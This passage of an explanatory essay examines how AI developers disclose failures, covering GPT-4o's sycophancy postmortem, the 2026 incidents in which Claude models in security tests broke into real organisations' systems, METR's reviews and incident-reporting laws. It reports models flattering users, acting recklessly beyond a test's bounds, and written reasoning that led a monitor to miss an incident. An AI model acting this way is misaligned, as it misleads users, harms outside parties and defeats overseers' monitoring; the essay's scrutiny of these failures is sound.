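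The second explanation was detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their concern, even though its rules for its models already discouraged flattery. The company released the update anyway, and admitted that this had been the wrong decision.

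It then promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as flattery or dishonesty, as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good.
- It would test for flattery before each release.
- It would give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some models early.
- It would announce even small updates.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarized this as testing a model's personality quirks the same way as safety risks.

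Later evidence shows more clearly that the model improved than that OpenAI kept its promises. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and reported that, on questions chosen to draw out flattery, the share of flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI had built the test it previously lacked, though it designed and ran that test itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has since blocked a release because its testers had a bad feeling about it. Its promise to announce small updates is also hard to check, because the release notes list only the updates it chose to announce.

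Many users wanted GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it that August. OpenAI returned it to paying customers within days, and a week later made GPT-5 warmer, saying its tests showed no increase in flattery. The ratings that had trained GPT-4o to flatter users measured something much like customers' attachment to the product. If OpenAI had judged its repair by that attachment, it might have concluded that it should never have fixed GPT-4o.

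### Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. In six of them, a Claude model had entered real systems, which belonged to a total of three outside organisations.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July, stopped all its security tests the same day and identified the incidents on the 24th. It notified the organisations on the 27th, but had reached only two of the three when it published an account on the 30th. Neither of those two had noticed anything.

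Anthropic's account in July was fairly reassuring. It said the models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was set up wrongly, and the models mistook what they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. It also took some comfort that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

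Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gave a less comfortable account and described the company's remedies. Anthropic had paused outside security tests of unreleased models and some of its own training. It had also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that their environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, and must tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of assuring it that it can't. Anthropic also admitted that a large security effort earlier in the year had overlooked tests run by other companies.

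In September Anthropic published a long assessment that withdrew part of the July account. The company conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The developer's researchers had tested this by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. In the worst incident, making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did until the evidence was unmistakable. The model that had stopped on its own, which was the reason for optimism in July, continued in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

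The assessment contained other things that a company would not enjoy publishing:

- The July search had missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up no others as serious.
- Anthropic had trained two versions of the model involved in the worst incident, and released the one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff had found that version more usable. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.
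- One of its monitors would probably have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it.
- In a simulated copy of that incident, two newer models still did serious harm in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for the original.

Given the last figure, the remedy is only partial. Anthropic can seal its test environments and monitor them more closely, but it has not removed the tendency that caused the problem.

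Outsiders disagreed about what the incidents showed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos concluded that the old basics of containing software still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI by three break-ins to one. TechSpot called the August statement a mea culpa in "classic corpo-speak". In *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the Italian firm noze pointed out that the September document contradicted the July one.

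The contradiction can count for or against the company. Anthropic named a cause within a week and got part of it wrong, as Gillespie and Dietz might have warned. But the evidence that the July account was wrong lay mostly in records that only Anthropic held, so a company that wanted to protect that account could have left it uncorrected. Anthropic's account changed because its own researchers kept investigating, unlike Cruise's, which changed because regulators learned what it had left out. Anthropic's researchers may have kept going partly because they knew METR would be investigating too.

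### Why should outsiders believe a developer's account?

One test of a disclosure is whether a less honest company would have published it too. The July disclosure does not clearly pass, because reporting that a model was capable enough to break into three organisations also advertises the model. The analyst's joke is therefore partly fair. The admission that Anthropic released a worse-behaved version because staff liked using it more is harder to read as a boast.

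A developer can also let an outside group examine its work. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them (METR). In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026).

On 5 November METR published two more documents on the same question, which matters because models that speed up research could make every other risk arrive sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

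The review also let the public compare what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) does. The public version, from August, stated that AI was speeding up research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate at just under two and added that the overall figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside the company could have known that without a reviewer who had seen both versions.

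The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its researchers had about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. They gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

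METR could reveal that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic made the redactions on the grounds that the material could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing a roadmap for competitors would make the danger worse (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was still worth having.

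McCandlish's reason is respectable, but a company with something to hide would give the same one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, so even METR's alarming conclusion was not clearly against the company's interests.

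Redaction and restricted access cause different problems. Suppose one developer in five is hiding a serious problem, and an assessor with full access would find it 80% of the time. If the assessor finds nothing, the chance that the developer is hiding a serious problem falls from 20% to about 5% (0.04 out of 0.84). If the developer withholds enough to cut the assessor's chance of finding the problem from 80% to 40%, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden problem only to about 13% (0.12 out of 0.92).

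Redaction doesn't affect these numbers, because the assessor has seen the evidence, but it prevents anyone else from finding mistakes in the assessor's reasoning. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, even though METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations and NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this arrangement, although she works at METR. Accountants can audit a company because they have agreed on how to measure profit. There is not yet an agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict is mostly expert opinion. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can argue about it and work out standards. Her argument directly conflicts with McCandlish's, though both are about safety. A possible compromise is for a government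 body to read the unredacted version, so that someone checks the evaluator's work.

Access has meanwhile improved. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would work with access much like an employee's, an arrangement separate from the November assessment. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

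Anthropic still chose its reviewer, as OpenAI does, and could presumably end the arrangement. METR also needs access from the companies it assesses, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though its May review suggests that this has not silenced it. Cruise's lawyers, by contrast, were working for Cruise.

### What developers have to report

Voluntary disclosure depends on the company's conscience or on whether it expects the facts to become public anyway. Cruise was legally required to report its crash to the road safety agency in writing, so leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian led to a fine and a criminal case. OpenAI broke no comparable duty by taking a week to explain what went wrong with GPT-4o.

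Lawmakers have since written some duties for AI developers. The main ones in Europe and the American states, along with the older medical rules that cover the hospital's tool, are these:

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary EU code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Since August 2025 |
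| EU medical device rules | Manufacturers, including makers of diagnostic software | A device fault that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days, and less for the gravest cases | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the largest ones | Chiefly death, injury or catastrophe from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Since January 2026 |
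| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The AI Act also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems such as benefits software. It was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Until the rules take effect, the duty would not cover a European tax office that repeated the Dutch scandal.

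The new rules would have done little in the other two cases. Under both the European and Californian definitions, flattery is a serious incident only if it causes somebody serious harm. Nobody has reported injuries from Anthropic's incidents, and the company found no attempt to evade its oversight, so California probably did not require a report. The European code is less clear, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them. Anthropic published six days after finding the incidents.

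Reports to officials don't necessarily inform the public. California law exempts them from public-records requests, and the state's emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The same law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That ban could matter more to outsiders, who usually have to rely on the developer's own statements.

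A duty to report also covers only the failures the developer finds out about. If the hospital were in the EU, the company behind its scan-reading tool would have to report a missed tumour that seriously harmed the patient, but it would learn of the miss only if the hospital discovered it and passed it on. Anthropic could search 481 million records for its failures because it had kept them. When the tool misses a tumour, the hospital's record shows only a scan marked clear, so the record alone doesn't reveal the mistake.
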